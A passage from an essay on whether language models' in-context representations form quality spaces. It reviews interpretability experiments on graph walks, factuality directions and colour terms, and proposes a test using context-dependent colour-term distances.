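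A model can predict a valid next word without representing the grid. If "bird" has followed "apple" before, the two are neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid prediction after "apple". Park and colleagues considered a simple version of this explanation, in which the model copies a neighbour once the current word has appeared earlier in the context. A model that did this should improve quickly, since after 50 random draws from a set of 25 words, any given word has an 87% chance of having appeared. But Llama improved slowly at first and then much faster, so they rejected this explanation.

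Arditi argues for a more realistic version in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads. A previous-token head copies information from each word into the state of the next one, and an induction head uses this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. After a long walk, Llama normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. This fell to about 40% with the 32 strongest induction heads switched off, about 30% with the 32 strongest previous-token heads switched off, and about 85% with 32 random heads switched off.

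The grid itself might come from the copying. In a walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a previous-token head mixes each word's state with those of its neighbours. Suppose "apple", "bird" and "car" form a chain and start with vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1, all at right angles, so that every pair is 1.41 units apart. Now add to each word the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\text{apple} = a + b, \qquad \text{bird} = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + c), \qquad \text{car} = c + b$$

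"Bird" is now halfway between the other two words, 0.71 units from each, while "apple" and "car" are still 1.41 units apart. One round of mixing has turned three unrelated words into a chain. Arditi applied the same mixing to random vectors for the 16 words and got a clear grid. In Llama, removing the induction heads made the model's predictions much worse but left the grid in place. Removing the previous-token heads broke up the grid.

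This explains a lot, but the copying starts with the second word of the text, and the grid becomes clear only much later. Arditi acknowledges that the toy model doesn't explain this delay.

Changing the arrangement and watching the predictions is a more direct test. Park and colleagues replaced only the first two principal components of the current word's state with those of another word on the ring. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. Replacing three components raised the figure to 77%. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, instead deleted three dimensions that contained most of the grid. The probability on valid next words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting three random dimensions made no difference. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads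 lowered the probability to 28%, and deleting the three grid dimensions as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance. The arrangement therefore seems to contribute to the model's predictions, even if copying produces it.

### Used now, but not later

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for causal effects with larger interventions. They wrote pairs of texts that ended with the same word, one from a grid and one from a ring, and replaced the final word's state in the ring text with its state in the grid text. A score of 0 meant that the model still preferred the ring's neighbours, and 1 meant that it preferred the grid's neighbours as strongly as in the grid text. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. They also added five times the average difference between grid and ring states to states in new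 ring texts. This scored 0.45, while random vectors of the same length and vectors made from shuffled labels scored close to 0.

The highest of these scores is the least informative, because replacing the final word's state near the top of the network inevitably replaces most of the prediction. The results from layer 16 and from adding the vector are better evidence that the states contain usable information about the graph.

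It is less clear that the information is the graph's overall shape. Kowalyshyn and colleagues point out that the substituted states made the model favour some neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring text. However, those states came from a 1,400-word grid text, and a walk that long almost certainly crossed all 24 links of the grid many times, so the states could have carried remembered pairs. The normalised energy in their ring texts also moved in the wrong direction, rising from 0.785 after a short text to 0.828 after a long one, although the difference was within the uncertainty.

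In another experiment, they mixed grid walks and ring walks over the same 16 words in equal amounts, and the states formed a grid along some directions and a ring along others at right angles to the first. Two words could then be close on the grid and far apart on the ring. A single distance between their states would blend the two, so Goodman's question of in what respect two things are similar applies even within one text.

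In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the new arrangement for anything else. They call a representation "deployable" for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't. They first repeated the rearrangement with grids and lines of 16 or 25 words in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. Energy generally fell, and the distances between states became more closely correlated with the distances on the grid or line.

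The researchers then changed only where the walk appeared. The models usually continued it correctly when it was in their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The hidden states were arranged about equally well in both cases, so a poor arrangement can't explain the failure.

In another task, examples of a hidden rule followed the walk, such as a rule that pairs each word with the word two squares below it. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. They got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid and generally did poorly elsewhere. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so those models could often work out the rule when given the grid. The words' states matched the grid less well during the examples than during the walk. The rearrangement seems to fade when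 the text moves on to something else, a bit like adaptation to a coloured light.

Larger reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with lines but failed on grids. These failures may not last, since much stronger models have replaced those tested, and David and Fomin found that the ability to use an arrangement given in the prompt improves sharply with model size.

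Lepori's results are compatible with Kowalyshyn's because Kowalyshyn and colleagues changed a state when the model was about to continue the walk, which is also when Lepori's models did well. Together with Ransome's deletions, these results suggest that the new distances help the model predict the next step of the walk that produced them but contribute little to other tasks. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar split using a different measure, the straightness of the path that the states trace from one token to the next. In grid walks, longer contexts made the path straighter, and predictions improved as it straightened. In question-and-answer prompts with a few worked examples, straightness had no consistent relation to success.

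### Directions that reverse

Even if tokens move, the dimensions of the space might keep their meanings, as lightness and hue do in the colour solid. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with factuality. They gave a 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model yes/no questions, each with the true answer or the false one, and recorded the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then used a simple classifier to find the direction that best separated true answers from false ones.

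They summarised how well the direction worked with a margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, summed over all questions. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, because the direction now ranks the false answer as more factual.

A prompt announcing "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, made the margin negative for basic science questions. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new direction was stable on opposite day but still reversed in longer conversations. After a conversation in which a chatbot claimed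 to be conscious, answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" changed sides, while answers about general science mostly did not. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the answers moved back and forth with the role. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

The direction is a fixed list of numbers, but statements can move from one end of it to the other. In the longer conversations, the science answers mostly stayed put, which suggests that the direction kept its meaning and some statements moved along it. That is a failure of position invariance. It is also a failure of distance invariance, because a statement about qualia that used to be close to the true science answers is now close to the false ones.

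Opposite day is harder to interpret in this way because all the answers moved. Perhaps the first direction always stood for whatever answer suits the situation, which is usually the true one, rather than for factuality. In that case, its meaning didn't change. Similarly, someone who thought an axis of colour space measured redness might discover that it measured redness relative to the surround. But if we can rename a dimension whenever its old name doesn't fit the results, the claim that dimensions are fixed becomes very hard to test.

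There is also some evidence that a direction's effects are not fixed, since pushing the model's states along the same direction sometimes changed its answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. A point in the space has a constant role only if the states of all the other tokens also stay the same, and in a long conversation they don't. Lampinen and colleagues note that they measured factuality after the answer had already appeared, so they couldn't check whether the direction they studied plays a causal role. Factuality is also not much like a sensory quality. Still, the results show that researchers can't assume a dimension found in one kind of text means the same thing in every other kind.

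### Does a quality space have to be used?

If most of a rearranged geometry has no effect on what the model does, the rearrangement may not matter for a theory of quality spaces. Williams discusses the same problem for representation, using three conditions from the philosophers Lee and Calder. The system must perform a task, the outcome must depend on a part of the system that resembles the things relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active in one location. The links between cells mirror the distances between locations, and on some models of route planning the rat uses these links to find the shortest path. A less accurate map would then lead to worse routes.

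In Park's experiments, the deletions suggest that how well the model predicts the next word depends partly on the grid-like arrangement. The third condition is more doubtful. Without its induction heads, Llama kept its grid but still predicted badly, so a good resemblance isn't enough. In Lepori's harder task, an arrangement that resembled the grid helped the model little.

But a quality space differs from a representation of the world, so it may not need to meet the same conditions. The human colour solid has to capture differences that the perceiver can use, though it doesn't have to resemble anything outside the perceiver. A distance that could never affect what the system does would therefore not be part of its quality space. This seems right even on Clark's account, because the similarities he relies on are ones that perceivers can find.

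An arrangement should be able to meet the requirement without being used in every task. People don't use the difference between scarlet and crimson when reading black print, but it is still part of their colour space because they could use it. Lepori defines "inert" relative to a context, so an arrangement that is inert in one task can still meet the requirement if the model uses it in another, such as continuing the walk.

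In the grid experiments, "apple" and "bird" have different neighbours and so need different predictions, which means the model has to distinguish them even as their states move closer together. If the distances between states were distances between qualities, moving two words closer should make them harder to tell apart. These experiments tested whether the model had learned which words are neighbours, not whether closer words are harder to tell apart. The first doesn't imply the second, since a person can know that two houses are next door to each other without finding them any harder to distinguish.

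### Meanings and qualities

A natural objection is that a prompt changes what a word stands for, not a quality. In a grid walk, "apple" is an arbitrary label for a square, and Park and colleagues describe the change as a new meaning. They cite experiments in which people saw pictures in an order generated by a similar walk on a hidden graph, and brain scans showed activity in the hippocampus and nearby cortex that reflected the graph. Presumably the pictures looked the same to them as before. They had learned something about the objects, but we wouldn't say that their visual quality space had been rearranged.

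The objection also applies to colour words. Yerkin, Kadyrgali and colleagues (*Semantic Context Matters*, 2026) sorted the colour names used for cosmetics, crayons and cars into 86 colour categories. The crayon names covered 50 of the categories, the cosmetics names covered 48, mostly warm tones, and the car names covered 40, with an emphasis on blues and greys. A name therefore tends to pick out different colours in different catalogues. If the state for "red" changes between a lipstick advert and a car brochure, the change may just reflect a difference in what the writers mean.

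David and Fomin's results support the objection, since the state at "Monday" kept the normal order while the state at the end of the question had the new one. This looks like a word with a stable place and a temporary use. Park's results fit the objection less well, because the states of the words themselves moved, so far that "apple" and "orange" became opposites.

A defender of hidden states can reply more generally that the distances between rows of the embedding table also come from how people use words, so they reflect meaning as much as the distances in later layers do. Someone who rejects hidden states because their distances reflect meaning should also reject the table, which leaves a text-only model with no quality space. That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't support using the table. And if the stimulus is a token, a model has no separate way of perceiving it that could stay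 the same while its meaning changes, except in so far as the model still treats it as the same token.

### A test with colour terms

Surround experiments measure both appearance and discrimination as the background changes. A researcher could do the same with the 11 basic English colour terms, which give 55 pairs, by varying the text that comes before them.

Some of the texts should change the setting without changing what the word refers to. For example, "The wall is green. The square painted on it is" could come before each colour term, with a different wall colour in each text. Others should change what the word refers to, as "The wine is" and "Her hair is" do. Hu and colleagues' neutral prompt could serve as the grey background. Several paraphrases of each text would show how much distances vary because of wording alone, and only changes larger than that should count as effects of context.

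For each text, the researcher would record the hidden states of the 11 terms at several layers and calculate the 55 distances. Ordinary straight-line distances work because any shift common to all the terms cancels out. The researcher could correlate the tables of distances from two texts, and could also use Kawakita and colleagues' stricter matching method to check whether each term in one text pairs up with itself in the other. That method can also be used beyond human ratings and chatbots. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that used both methods to compare 16 networks with people's colour judgements.

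Measuring discrimination takes more work. After every text the researcher would add the same unfinished sentence, such as "The colour just mentioned is most like", and record the model's probabilities for the next token. Then they would gradually blend the state for "red" into the one for "orange", much as the JND test for the embedding table would blend two rows. The change in the output has a natural measure, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

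$$T = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \lvert p(v) - q(v) \rvert$$

Someone who sees one token, drawn at random from either $p$ or $q$, can guess its source correctly with probability at most $(1 + T)/2$. A threshold of 75% correct therefore corresponds to $T = 0.5$. The distance from "red" to "orange" would be the number of steps of this size between them. The later words have already drawn on the original "red" in lower layers, so the researcher should blend the states there too, or the count will be too low.

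If the wall's colour changes the distances and the step counts change with them, the model's space stretches with context, as human colour space does near a uniform surround. We could then test whether it stretches in the same way. People tell colours apart best when the surround is similar to them, so a red wall should add more steps between "red" and "orange" than a blue wall does.

If the distances change but the counts stay the same, the geometry is at least partly inert, and the counts would be a better basis for a quality space. The counts could also change while the distances stay the same, because a model could become more sensitive to a difference without the states moving apart. That would show that straight-line distance is the wrong measure. If neither changes, the model has distance invariance for these words, although all of them could still have moved together. To test whether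 they did, the researcher could insert the state for "red" from the wine sentence into the neutral prompt and see whether the model treats it as "red" or as something closer to "purple".

Comparing the wall and wine sentences addresses the objection about meaning. If only the wine and hair sentences change the distances, context is probably changing what the words refer to. If the wall sentences change them too, that explanation is less plausible, because "red" names the colour of a painted square in every wall sentence. People should also do a version of the task. Readers of these sentences see neither the wall nor the square, so the fairest comparison would have one group rate the similarity of the colour words after each sentence and a separate group look at real squares on real walls.
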